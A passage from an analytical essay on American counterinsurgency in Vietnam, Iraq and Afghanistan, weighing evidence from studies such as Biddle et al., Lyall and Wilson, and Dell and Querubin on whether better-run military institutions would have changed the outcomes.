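Admirers of CORDS are at least half right to conclude that it had won its part of the war and that Saigon then lost a different one. But the army that collapsed in 1975 belonged to the state that pacification was supposed to strengthen, and Prados points to the many Viet Cong agents and supporters who emerged as Saigon fell. Better security in the villages had not produced a government that many people would fight for. Komer himself claims that pacification had its best chance before 1964 or 1965, while the war was still mainly an insurgency, and the events of 1975 cannot disprove that.

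### The surge in Iraq

On 10 January 2007 President George W. Bush announced about 30,000 more troops for Iraq and a new commander, David Petraeus. Under the previous commander, American units had mostly worked from large fortified bases, patrolled in vehicles and prepared to hand over to Iraqi forces. Petraeus moved them into small posts in the neighbourhoods, sent them out on foot and made them responsible for protecting Iraqi civilians. A few colonels, including H.R. McMaster in Tal Afar in 2005 and Sean MacFarland in Ramadi in 2006, had tried this before Petraeus required it everywhere.

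In April Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, lengthened Army tours from twelve months to fifteen because he needed the troops. The change also reduced handovers by a fifth while it lasted. Command was still formally divided, as it had been in 2003, but Petraeus and the new ambassador, Ryan Crocker, worked from a joint plan and testified to Congress together. Their partnership suggests that cooperation can replace unity of command for a while, though this depends on who holds the jobs.

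The results came quickly. American deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December. Civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500 over the same period, and were around 200 a month from the middle of 2008.

Local alliances had also changed. From the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribes and insurgents who had fought the Americans began to turn against their own ally, al-Qaeda in Iraq, in a movement called the Awakening. The United States paid them about $300 a month each and called them the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007 there were 100,000 of them.

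In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate the effects of the surge from those of the Awakening. They used 193,264 military records of violent incidents between 2004 and 2008, and interviewed seventy coalition officers about what had happened in their areas.

Their best evidence that the surge mattered comes from four earlier, failed attempts by Sunnis to change sides. In 2004 the Albu Nimr, a larger tribe than the one that later started the Awakening, offered to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq. The Americans could spare only a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with them, and the alliance collapsed after al-Qaeda in Iraq killed many of the tribesmen. In late 2005 seventeen elders formed the Anbar People's Council and sent men to join the police. By the end of January al-Qaeda in Iraq had killed almost half the founders, and the council disbanded. The 2006 attempt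 began in MacFarland's area, where American troops were already living among the people they protected. Its leader died in a bombing in 2007, but the movement survived.

To test whether the surge would have been enough without the Awakening, Biddle and colleagues looked at 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had started work. They measured each month's incidents as a percentage of the area's worst month, and compared the trends in the three months before and after that date. On average, violence fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq started and by 5.8 points a month afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Only three clearly fitted the view that the surge alone had worked, and the other eleven were ambiguous. In two of these, in Diyala province, violence had dropped without the Sons of Iraq, but only during operations with more than three times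 the average density of troops.

"Testing the Surge" estimates that if violence had kept falling at the rate seen before the Awakening, it would still have been at mid-2006 levels when the last surge brigade left in July 2008. Reaching the calm Iraq achieved could have taken more than three years of fighting with surge-level forces. The paper concludes that both the surge and the Awakening were necessary. American troops protected the insurgents who defected, who in turn told them who the remaining insurgents were, where they slept and where they had planted bombs. After four years of collecting data on the insurgency, the coalition got much of the information it still lacked from former insurgents.

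The before-and-after comparison may credit the Sons of Iraq with effects that had other causes. Nearly half the areas got their Sons of Iraq before August 2007, while the last surge brigades were arriving or had just arrived. That August the main Shiite militia, the Mahdi Army, declared a ceasefire. The months after the Sons of Iraq started were therefore often months that also had more American troops and fewer active enemies. Biddle and colleagues found faster declines whatever interval they used, from one month to twelve, but this does not remove the problem. They would answer that the ceasefire was itself partly a result of the Awakening, because Shiites had less need of a militia that robbed them once the Sunni threat receded. That is plausible, but they cannot show it with their incident data.

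Other researchers dispute when the violence began to fall. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, used the same type of incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge and begun to decline before Bush announced it. Biddle and colleagues date the fall in total incidents from May 2007. If the earlier date is right, the surge may have sped up the decline but cannot have started it.

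The officers' accounts of Baghdad are a poor fit for another explanation, that the killing stopped because Shiite militias had finished driving Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods. After the Mahdi Army emptied a mixed district of Sunnis, it used the district as a base for attacking the wholly Sunni one next door. By mid-2007 it had taken perhaps half of the Sunni heartland in the west of the city, which left plenty still to attack. But the militia's advance does help explain the Awakening, because Sunnis who were losing Baghdad had good reason to want American protection.

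It is also hard to tell which part of the reform mattered. Petraeus's executive officer, writing in the journal Azure, gave the credit to the strategy of protecting the population rather than to the reinforcements. Biddle and colleagues tend to agree, because the surge increased American strength by only about 20 percent. But Petraeus applied the new methods everywhere at once, so they had no comparison areas where extra troops used the old methods. The effects of the longer tours and the partnership with Crocker are hard to isolate for the same reason.

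The calm lasted for several years. The Sons of Iraq had made their bargain with American officers, and many of their leaders had asked those officers to keep Iraqi government forces away from them. From late 2008 Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government took over paying them. It arrested some of their leaders, and many members never got the jobs it had promised. Maliki also gave army commands to loyalists. After the Americans left in December 2011, he moved against senior Sunni politicians and his forces broke up Sunni protests. When the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, attacked Mosul in June 2014, the army units there collapsed within days.

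### The surge in Afghanistan

General McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009 with much the same ideas as Petraeus, who replaced him a year later. The number of American troops roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, a far larger proportional increase than in Iraq. The United States also sent more civilians and much more money.

Soldiers and Marines drove the Taliban out of parts of Helmand and Kandahar, but results across the country were poor. American deaths declined from about 500 in 2010 to about 310 in 2012, but the United Nations' count of civilian deaths kept rising until 2011. The coalition announced that enemy attacks had fallen by 7 percent in 2012, then withdrew the figure because of an error and said there had been no decline. By 2016 the Taliban had retaken much of Helmand. SIGAR concludes from the lack of progress after the surge that more resources were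 unlikely to solve the basic problems.

Troop density cannot explain much of the difference between Afghanistan and Iraq. At the end of 2006, just before its surge, Iraq had about 478,000 foreign and Iraqi troops and police for some 30 million people, or 16 per thousand. Afghanistan had about 430,000 at the height of its surge for a population of similar size, or a little over 14 per thousand. This was somewhat lower, but Iraq had been extremely violent with 16 per thousand before its surge.

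The reform was less complete in Afghanistan. The ambassador, Karl Eikenberry, warned Washington against McChrystal's plan in cables that soon leaked. Crocker did not take over the embassy until July 2011, the month Petraeus left. SIGAR describes a strategy that no agency could take full charge of, because the State Department was supposed to lead the rebuilding without the staff or money, while the Pentagon had both but lacked the expertise. Army tours returned to twelve months in 2008 and fell to nine in 2012. A supporter of the institutional explanation could fairly say that the Americans never repeated in Afghanistan the reform they had made in Iraq.

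Yet the most important difference was probably the lack of an Awakening. Petraeus supported arming Afghan villagers, partly in imitation of the Sons of Iraq, but Biddle and colleagues pointed out during the surge that these villagers were not organised insurgents changing sides. Arming them did not shrink the Taliban, and they had no inside knowledge to offer. Few Taliban had a reason to defect, since no rival militia was conquering their neighbourhoods. They also knew that President Obama had promised to start withdrawing troops in July 2011. The deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because Iraq's insurgents also knew that the surge there was temporary.

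The Iraqi data support this view. The areas that Biddle and colleagues studied had the new doctrine, and in most cases the extra troops, before they had Sons of Iraq. In the intervening months, violence fell slowly on average, and in half the areas it was still rising. Afghanistan looked rather like Iraq would have looked if the Sons of Iraq had never formed.

### Calmer districts and the end of the war

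All three reforms produced some improvement where the Americans applied them. This did not lead to a lasting victory in any of the three wars, although the result in Iraq was much less one-sided than in the others. Part of the reason is that the improvement was measured by figures such as monthly counts of attacks, which fall when insurgents are beaten, when they accept a truce, and when they decide to wait. Only the first of these necessarily leaves the government stronger.

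The reforms also changed the American side far more than the allied one. The gains were lost when the local government's army faced a serious attack without American troops beside it, in South Vietnam in 1975, northern Iraq in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2021. In Iraq the loss is linked quite directly to the local government, because the calm depended on a bargain between Sunni fighters and American officers that Maliki's government had little interest in keeping. A better American chain of command could not have enforced that bargain after 2011.

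The reforms came late, so their results don't rule out the institutional explanation. CORDS began two years after the first American combat units arrived, the Iraq surge almost four years after the invasion, and the Afghan surge about eight years into the war. By then American voters were losing patience, so even a reform that worked had little time left. Biddle and colleagues think pacifying Iraq without the Awakening would have taken so long that the United States would very probably have stopped fighting first.

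## Do better-run militaries defeat insurgencies more often?

The reforms in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan each changed one army in the middle of one war. To find out whether well-run armies win more often, researchers have to compare many armies and many wars, and measure how good each army's institutions were. Archives seldom record how honest an army's reports were or how much its officers knew about their districts, so researchers use proxies such as soldiers per vehicle, written doctrine, troop numbers, or a historian's opinion of how quickly the army learned.

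Equipment, doctrine and judgements about learning can all mislead as measures of how well a military is run. An army with thousands of tanks may have excellent officers and honest reports. Doctrine describes what an army is supposed to do, and Komer found that practice in Vietnam had little to do with official policy. Judgements about learning are risky because historians already know who won and may assume that the winner must have learned something.

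A poor proxy can also hide a real effect. Suppose institutional quality correlates with winning at 0.5, and the proxy correlates with institutional quality at 0.3. If the proxy has no other connection with winning, its correlation with winning will be only 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3). Institutional quality would explain 25 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.5²), but the proxy would explain about 2 percent (0.15²).

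### Armies that foraged and armies that drove

The largest study of this kind, Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. They counted a war as a government victory if the government destroyed the rebels' organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. The Great Powers won nearly 81 percent of their wars before the First World War and 40 percent of those after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 percent, so whatever changed affected strong and weak states about equally.

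Lyall and Wilson think the main cause was how armies supplied themselves. A nineteenth-century army took most of its food and fodder from the surrounding country, often by force, so its soldiers dealt with local people constantly and learned the languages, the local quarrels and who held power. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases, and needs many of its soldiers to run its machines. It meets fewer local people and has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them towards the rebels. Lyall and Wilson call this lack of local knowledge "information starvation", and it could affect even an army with aerial photographs and a mainframe computer in Saigon.

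To test the idea, they counted the soldiers per armoured vehicle in each government's army in the year before the war, for 167 wars after 1917. The least mechanised quarter of armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had between 11 and 108. The estimated chance of a government victory was 50 percent lower for the most mechanised group than for the least, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent, after allowing for terrain, type of government, foreign help for the rebels and several other factors. For the change from foraging to mechanised warfare, the published range is a fall of 33 to 155 percent, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The direction of these estimates is more reliable than their size.

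The pattern held up in several checks, including a comparison of armies within the same decade. That comparison matters because nationalism and mass media also spread during the twentieth century, and either could have made insurgents harder to beat. One supporting result is less convincing. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those that used 25 or fewer won 41 of 103. But governments seldom send a fleet of helicopters against a rebellion they are already crushing, so they may have used more helicopters in wars that were already difficult.

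Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto published a reply in 2010 arguing that mechanisation does not explain the outcomes of these wars. The original study's figures give this criticism considerable support. Mechanisation alone improved the statistical model's fit by only about 2 percent, and all the variables together improved it by 11 percent. Some other variables also had larger estimated effects than mechanisation. Substantial foreign support for the rebels cut a government's chance of victory by 87 percent, and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 percent. American soldiers were foreigners in all three wars, and in Vietnam and Afghanistan the insurgents had shelter and supplies across a border.

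Using the study to support the institutional explanation also raises a more basic problem. Lyall and Wilson largely rejected military bureaucracy as the reason armies kept mechanising, because the armies of democracies and dictatorships, and of strong and weak states, all did it. If they are right, an army that retained every lesson and had truthful officers would still have struggled in a counterinsurgency, because it would still have brought tanks and lived on a base. One could reply, as Komer argued, that an army which keeps preparing for the wrong war has an institutional failing. But the US Army kept its tanks to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, which never came.

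Their list of countries with well above average results includes the United States. The list covers two centuries and leaves out the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which were unresolved at the start of 2006. Still, the American result counts against the view that American institutions are especially bad at fighting insurgencies.

### Two divisions in northern Iraq

National statistics cannot show whether soldiers in vehicles learn less, so Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that held neighbouring areas of Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, with an armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st Airborne Division, which Petraeus then commanded, had one vehicle for every 68 soldiers, and most were unarmoured Humvees.

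The 101st Airborne Division sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th Infantry Division averaged 169, mostly in vehicles, though it had 75 percent more soldiers. Tips from Iraqis to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week in January 2004. The 101st arrested an average of 11 people a day, and the 4th arrested 33. The Army's inspector general found that the 4th was seizing whole villages because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. Insurgents attacked about five times a day in the 101st's area, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq, and the 4th had the highest known rate.

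A river split the small city of Sharqat between the two divisions. The 101st patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th occasionally drove through the western half. As the west became more lawless, the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole city. Bremer's Coalition Provisional Authority refused because it thought this would set a bad precedent.

Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive, with good reason. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost power and jobs. The 101st's area included large numbers of Kurds, who mostly welcomed the Americans. Wilson had been a division's chief of plans in Iraq, and much of the detailed evidence comes from the 101st's own records. The 101st's success also did not last. A much smaller force replaced it in early 2004, and that November most of the police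 in Mosul, the area's main city, deserted when insurgents attacked. The foot patrols may have been keeping the peace, or the insurgents may have been waiting for the division to leave.

Both divisions belonged to the same army, with the same promotion system and roughly the same length of tour. Most of the alleged institutional failings were therefore equally present in both, yet their results differed greatly. The remaining possible explanations are equipment, the local population and the commanders. Raymond Odierno, who led the 4th, returned during the surge as Petraeus's senior operational commander and put soldiers into small neighbourhood posts, so he was evidently able to use the other division's approach.

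### Tanks in Ramadi

Van Wie, an American infantry officer who has taught at West Point, tested the argument further with Jacob Walden. American and British units in Iraq replaced one another on a schedule, so a district could have tanks one year and light infantry the next. Van Wie and Walden recorded how mechanised each district's battalions were in each month from 2004 to 2008 and compared this with civilian casualties. Ground forces caused 62 percent of the incidents in which the government side hurt civilians, so they mattered more than aircraft here.

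They found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, which probably spared hundreds of Iraqis. They suggest that armour gives soldiers time. A protected crew can wait to see who is shooting, and its commander can check the target before anyone fires. The vehicle's stabilised gun is also more accurate. Soldiers on foot have to shoot back at once, and may call in artillery or helicopters if they are in trouble.

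The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy units lose wars because they harm civilians. A less flattering explanation for their better record is that crews who stay in their vehicles meet fewer civilians. Commanders may also have sent heavy units to the most dangerous districts, but that would normally make their record worse, so it does not explain the result. Van Wie notes that Marius Mehrl's analysis of conflicts from 1986 to 2016 found no significant relationship between mechanisation and the civilian casualties that governments caused. Iraq may have been unusual, or it may have been the only place with good enough data to show an effect.

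In their second article, Van Wie and Walden argue that tanks help drive strong insurgents out of a place, and that soldiers on foot become more important afterwards, when the remaining insurgents are hiding among civilians and only civilians can point them out. Their main case is MacFarland's armoured brigade in Ramadi, which faced close to 100 attacks a day when it arrived in 2006. Its tanks led the clearing of the city. The brigade then set up twelve outposts and sent out more foot patrols, and the violence declined steadily over its nine months there.

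They conclude that the way commanders used a unit mattered more than its equipment. The Awakening began in the same place during the same months, so the brigade's methods cannot fully explain its success. But the case refutes a strict version of the mechanisation argument, because a unit built around tanks did gather good local intelligence. It also makes the statistical problem harder, because a researcher can count an army's tanks before a war but can usually recognise skilful use of them only after it has worked.

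### Bombing and the rounding rule

The most careful evidence about American methods in Vietnam comes from an arithmetic quirk in how hamlets were graded. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) used grades from the revised Hamlet Evaluation System, which a computer calculated from the answers to 169 questions using a Bayesian method. To design the method, programmers asked officers how likely each answer would be in a secure or an insecure hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the programmers dropped the extreme replies and averaged the rest.

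The computer gave each hamlet scores between 1 and 5 on nineteen topics, rounded them to whole numbers, and combined them into one grade. In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B, and one scoring 4.7 and 4.5 would get an A. The two hamlets would be practically identical, but planners saw only the grades and used them as one of several guides for choosing where to bomb. Comparing hamlets just on either side of such thresholds therefore comes close to an experiment that assigns bombing at random.

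The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair and from surviving data tapes. They found that in the quarter after grading, the share of months with bombing or shelling near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in hamlets just above it, compared with an average of 28 percent. In 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners, there was no such difference.

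Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average level made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have an active guerrilla squad. On average, 38 percent of villages had one. The squads were made up of local people, so the increase cannot be due only to fighters moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also made the Viet Cong's political apparatus 25 points more likely to be active and the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and fewer people joined non-communist organisations.

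These figures are bigger than the observable differences at a threshold. Over the rest of the war, being just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points. Multiplying this by 1.03, the estimated effect on guerrilla squads, gives a difference of about 4.5 points. To reach 27 points, Dell and Querubin scaled the result up to the average level of bombing, which was strikes in 26 percent of months, and assumed that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. The usual margin of error puts that estimate between about 5 and 49 points. Bombing probably made things worse, but how much worse is quite uncertain.

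The grades and the bombing also reinforced each other. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade, and a lower grade made more bombing likely. No adviser had to lie for this to happen, and longer tours would not have stopped it. The system had no one checking whether hamlets became safer after the bombing. Analysts in Saigon might have noticed the problem using their own tapes. A simple comparison can mislead, because planners tended to bomb places that were already getting worse, but Dell and Querubin's simpler estimates were similar to the ones based on the thresholds.

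The method measures only the effect of bombing hamlets that planners chose because of a slightly lower grade, which usually means they had no detailed intelligence about a target. When they had such intelligence, they would have bombed regardless of the grade, so the method cannot measure what those strikes achieved. It also cannot establish whether South Vietnam would have survived with less bombing.

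### Across the Marines' boundary

Dell and Querubin also compared the Marines with the Army. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions until March 1970, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The boundary between them followed existing province lines, and before the Marines arrived, the Viet Cong attacked hamlets on both sides at similar rates. If the Marines' emphasis on protecting villages worked, hamlets just inside their region should have done better than hamlets just outside it.

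Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and suffered far fewer attacks. They also had better schools and health care. Opinion surveys covered only 13 hamlets that close to the boundary, so Dell and Querubin used survey responses from up to 100 kilometres away. In this wider area, people on the Marines' side were 16 percentage points more likely to say that they liked Americans.

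A gap of 56 points is hard to believe when only 32 percent of the hamlets had armed Viet Cong present on average. An estimate like that depends heavily on where the statistical model's lines fall on the map. The Viet Cong's political apparatus was no less present on the Marines' side, and the Marines' advantage on an overall index of security was too small to distinguish from chance. The Marines may have kept armed guerrillas away without removing the organisation that recruited them.

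Dell and Querubin also describe a supporting study by Austin Long of districts that the Army took over from a Marine division in 1967. The Army fired much more ammunition than the Marines had, even on days when it did not meet the enemy. Of the rounds it fired there, 88 percent had no specific target and were meant to keep the enemy uneasy. People also became refugees five times as fast as they had under the Marines.

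This is probably the best available comparison of two military institutions fighting the same enemy at the same time. Both services had recruits with similar test scores and sent men home individually after about a year. The Marines had spent decades policing small countries in the Caribbean, while the Army had formed its habits in large wars. But the services also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their ideas about fighting. For example, Marine officers could stay in combat posts for a full year, while Army officers usually changed after six months. Dell and Querubin found similar effects in every quarter, so longer-serving officers probably do not explain the whole difference.

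Both regions fell to the North Vietnamese army within weeks of each other in spring 1975, so the local advantage did not decide the war.

### Scorecards and troop numbers

Some researchers have tried to score each government's overall conduct of a war. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. It adds 41 cases to the 30 in RAND's *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, which divided each war into phases and recorded 76 factors that might have helped or hindered the government. Scoring by phase lets readers see whether a government changed its methods before the course of the war changed.

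In the larger study, three factors were present in every government victory and never all present in a defeat: the government reduced the insurgents' supply of recruits, money and weapons, it and its forces were committed to winning, and they adapted when the enemy did. Adaptability is close to what people mean by a well-run army, so the finding supports the institutional explanation.

The three factors' perfect record across RAND's 30 wars is weaker evidence for the institutional explanation than it appears. One factor, cutting off the insurgents' recruits and weapons, is nearly the same thing as beating them. The people who scored adaptability and commitment knew who had won, and a losing government rarely looks adaptable in hindsight. Coincidences are also likely, because 76 factors yield 70,300 possible sets of three, and with only 30 wars some of those sets would separate winners from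 losers by luck. RAND reduced this risk by testing ideas that earlier writers had already proposed. Its measure of commitment also covers the local government, and no reform of the American army could have given the governments in Saigon or Kabul that commitment.

Troop numbers are much easier to measure. The Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeated a common rule that a government needs at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman checked this rule against 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no sign that 20 per 1,000, or any other number, was a reliable threshold. More troops seemed to help somewhat, but their number was a poor guide to who would win.

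Friedman's result may understate the value of troops, because governments send more of them to wars that are going badly. Taken at face value, though, it means that something other than troop numbers explains most of the outcomes. Candidates include institutional quality, the country's politics, the strength of the rebels and help from abroad.

### Malaya and Vietnam

John Nagl, an American officer, made the best-known case that institutional quality matters in fighting insurgencies in *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife* (2002). He compared the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, from 1948 to 1960, with the American one in Vietnam. The British began with large jungle sweeps that found few guerrillas, then changed course. From 1950 Harold Briggs moved roughly half a million rural Chinese into guarded villages and set up committees in which soldiers, police and officials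 planned together. In 1952 Gerald Templer took charge of both the civil government and military operations. The army opened a jungle warfare school and wrote down what worked.

Nagl thinks the British could correct their initial mistake because their army was small, had long experience of colonial policing, and let junior officers' ideas reach the top. The US Army had people with similar ideas in Vietnam, but its leaders went on looking for big battles. Both armies started with much the same mistake, which strengthens the comparison somewhat, because a difference in initial doctrine would not explain why only one of them corrected it.

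But Malaya was a much easier war. The guerrillas never had more than about 8,000 fighters, who came overwhelmingly from the Chinese minority, and no friendly state across the border supplied them with weapons or regular divisions. Britain also governed the colony and could offer it independence, which came in 1957 and left the rebels with less to fight for. Even if the American army had learned as quickly as the British, it would still have faced the North Vietnamese army.

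Jacqueline Hazelton disputes the usual account of what the British learned. In *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy* (2017), she argues that governments in Malaya and two other supposed model campaigns won by making deals with local elites and using force on civilians to cut off the insurgents' supplies, and that winning popular support mattered little. In Malaya, the British moved half a million people behind barbed wire, which fits her account fairly well. If she is right, part of what the British learned was how to coerce people efficiently.

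Britain's record elsewhere is the more useful check because it shows how the same army did in different wars. Lyall and Wilson classify Aden, where Britain fought nationalist insurgents from 1963 to 1967, as a defeat. The same army had finished its campaign in Malaya only a few years earlier. On a scale where a defeat counts as 0, a draw as 1 and a victory as 2, Britain averaged 1.51 across its 43 wars in their data, while other governments averaged 1.21. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than a third of the distance between a draw and a victory. Some of it may come from the nineteenth century, when almost every government usually won.

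### How much difference do institutions make?

The quality of an army's methods seems to explain a good deal of the variation in outcomes between districts and a smaller part of the variation between wars. Within Vietnam and Iraq, areas under different services or commanders sometimes differed greatly in attacks and in what local people told the soldiers. Between wars, even Lyall and Wilson's full set of variables left most of the variation unexplained. Institutions could explain well over the 2 percent that mechanisation accounts for, since vehicles are a poor measure of institutions. A share above half would be surprising, given how much foreign support and foreign occupation matter, and how differently the same British army fared in Malaya and Aden.

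That is a guess, because none of these studies measured the failings usually blamed for the American defeats, such as officers shading their reports, units not learning from the ones before them, or too many people having to agree before anyone could act. They counted vehicles, bombs, troops and patrols instead. The studies do establish that armies with the same enemy can get very different results from different methods, and that an army can collect 169 answers about every hamlet and use them in ways that make its own position worse.

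## Could sound institutions have won these wars?

Better methods made some districts of Vietnam and Iraq much safer, but they may not have been enough to win either war. The strongest rival to the institutional explanation is that the American government worked roughly as it should have. Officials warned the presidents that the odds in Vietnam were poor, but the presidents fought on because they thought losing would be worse. On this view, better institutions would have delivered the same warnings, and the presidents would have made the same choice.

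### What the presidents knew

*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) makes this case from a study of how the United States entered and escalated the war. Leslie Gelb had directed the team that compiled the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, and Richard Betts was a political scientist. They argue that the presidents knew the risks and were clear about their aims. The system "worked" in the narrow sense that it achieved its purpose, keeping the communists from taking South Vietnam, until Congress cut support for Saigon in the mid-1970s.

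Gelb had defended an earlier version of the argument in a December 1971 letter, which describes the presidents as brakemen. They refused to withdraw because they believed that one communist victory would lead to others, and that losing a country to communism would make the United States hard to govern. They also rejected the generals' largest plans, which were almost the only ones that came with a promise of victory. In 1964 and 1965 the Joint Chiefs said they could promise success in the air war only if they were free to bomb every target from the start, in an eight-week campaign. Johnson approved the targets gradually over four years.

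*Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) reports that in late 1965 Robert McNamara privately estimated that the Vietnam War might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, and admitted that even these would not guarantee success. Two years later Westmoreland and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who were optimistic in public, told Johnson that the war would go on indecisively with the troops they had. They said it could last three years with 95,000 more troops, or two years with 195,000 more. Johnson authorised 55,000.

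If Johnson was hearing these forecasts from his own commanders, inflated reports from the field cannot be the main reason he kept fighting. But the forecasts do not show that he expected to lose. Gelb himself says that the presidents went on "with a mixture of hope and doom", and that they were often optimistic. They hoped that a small, poor country would have a breaking point when it faced American power. Their mistake was about the enemy rather than about hamlets or American troops.

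The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, thought the war owed much more to ignorance and muddle. He pointed out in The New York Review of Books that Maxwell Taylor, a major participant, had called the intelligence "very poor", which does not suggest a system that worked. But Schlesinger guessed that Taylor meant tactical intelligence, and a government can be well informed about its chances even if it knows little about where the enemy's battalions are.

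### Komer's answer

Komer wrote before the book appeared, but he had read Gelb's earlier article and found much of it compelling. He agrees that the presidents acted knowingly and that each did only what seemed necessary at the time. He thinks this explains why the United States fought, but not why it achieved so little with what it spent. He blames execution more than policy for that, and quotes Taylor's complaint that in Vietnam it was never difficult to decide what should be done, but almost impossible to get it done. The presidents misjudged what half a million troops would accomplish, even if they knew that the odds were long.

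Gelb and Komer are therefore both partly right, and they disagree less than they seem to. It is harder to know what the presidents would have done with a more efficient war effort. A president who wants only to avoid defeat this year may respond to greater efficiency by committing fewer resources. If better-run agencies had produced the same security with half the resources, Johnson might have maintained the same stalemate with 275,000 troops instead of 550,000. This would not have beaten Hanoi, but a stalemate that takes fewer resources is easier to sustain, and Americans did lose patience with the war.

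In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist long associated with RAND, disputed Richard Barnet's argument that the war stemmed from the structure of the national security agencies. He too thought the chances of winning had been poor from the start, because the communists had an experienced organisation left over from the war against France, while their opponents in the South were weak and divided. He calculated that the United States could raise more than 20 million soldiers, over one for every person in North Vietnam, but no president could have done this for so limited a purpose. The government kept the generals' objective but gave them less than they said it required. Wohlstetter preferred a slower effort to build a government in Saigon and protect the population, but he said this would have taken years and might also have failed.

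### Unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributes such defeats in general to the two sides' unequal stakes. The great power can occupy the insurgents' country, so the war is total for them. It is limited for the great power, which can lose without being in any danger because the insurgents cannot invade its homeland. Its leaders have to weigh the war against taxes, elections and their other goals, and if they do not win quickly, opposition at home grows until they withdraw.

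Mack's examples show how little of its strength a great power uses in such a war. The United States never had more than about 0.25 percent of its population in Vietnam. When the Vietnamese destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, they defeated only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but France gave up the war. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' organisation in the capital, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still left within four years, partly because the army's use of torture had helped turn the French public against the war.

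Better organisation does not give a distant country a greater stake in a war, but great powers have also won wars in which they had less at stake than their enemies. Britain was in no danger from the guerrillas in Malaya, yet it fought them for twelve years and won. Mack's argument depends on the war being long enough, and its losses heavy enough, to divide the great power at home, and institutions affect both. An army that loses fewer men and wins over more villages each year gives its government more time, and so has a better chance of winning before divisions at home end the war.

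### An enemy who can refuse to fight

The communists could defeat Westmoreland's strategy of attrition by avoiding battle. Suppose a guerrilla army can replace 6,000 men a month and loses 60 in a typical fight. It can keep up 100 fights a month indefinitely. If the Americans become twice as deadly, the guerrillas lose 120 men in each fight, but they can cut back to 50 fights a month and still replace their losses. The Americans would gain something, because they would face fewer attacks, but they would not destroy the guerrillas as long as the guerrillas had somewhere to rest between fights.

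Hanoi had such places in Laos, Cambodia and North Vietnam. Westmoreland repeatedly asked for permission to send troops into Laos, Cambodia and the zone along the North Vietnamese border, and in March 1967 he told Johnson that the war could otherwise go on indefinitely. Johnson refused, largely because he feared that China would intervene as it had in Korea. Betts repeats a story from Colonel Harry Summers, who told a North Vietnamese officer in 1973 that the communists had never beaten American troops in a major battle. The officer agreed but said this was irrelevant.

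The Taliban's leaders lived in Pakistan, and their fighters could recover there. The United States could not easily punish Pakistan, because many American supplies reached Afghanistan by Pakistani roads. A single American commander with perfect information could have located more of the Taliban's refuges, but the president would still have had to decide whether to risk a conflict with Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons.

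### Allies who could not be replaced

Saigon was weak partly because it had more to do than its enemy. Komer writes that the insurgents could concentrate on destroying the government's authority, while the government had to fight them and build a modern state at the same time. He compares the Saigon government to Chiang Kai-shek's US-backed regime in China in the 1940s, which cared more about its Chinese rivals than about defeating the Japanese. In June 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed the war, called South Vietnam "a country with an army and no government".

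American officials seldom used the leverage their aid gave them, but they had reason to be cautious. A threat to cut off aid works only if the ally believes it, and South Vietnamese leaders could see that cutting them off would bring about the defeat the aid was meant to prevent. Reform threatened their own positions, so they promised it, delayed it and kept receiving the money. The government in Kabul seems to have made a similar calculation. SIGAR listed its disbelief that the United States would leave among six reasons for its fall (Myers, 2022, *Afghan government didn’t think US would actually leave, report finds*).

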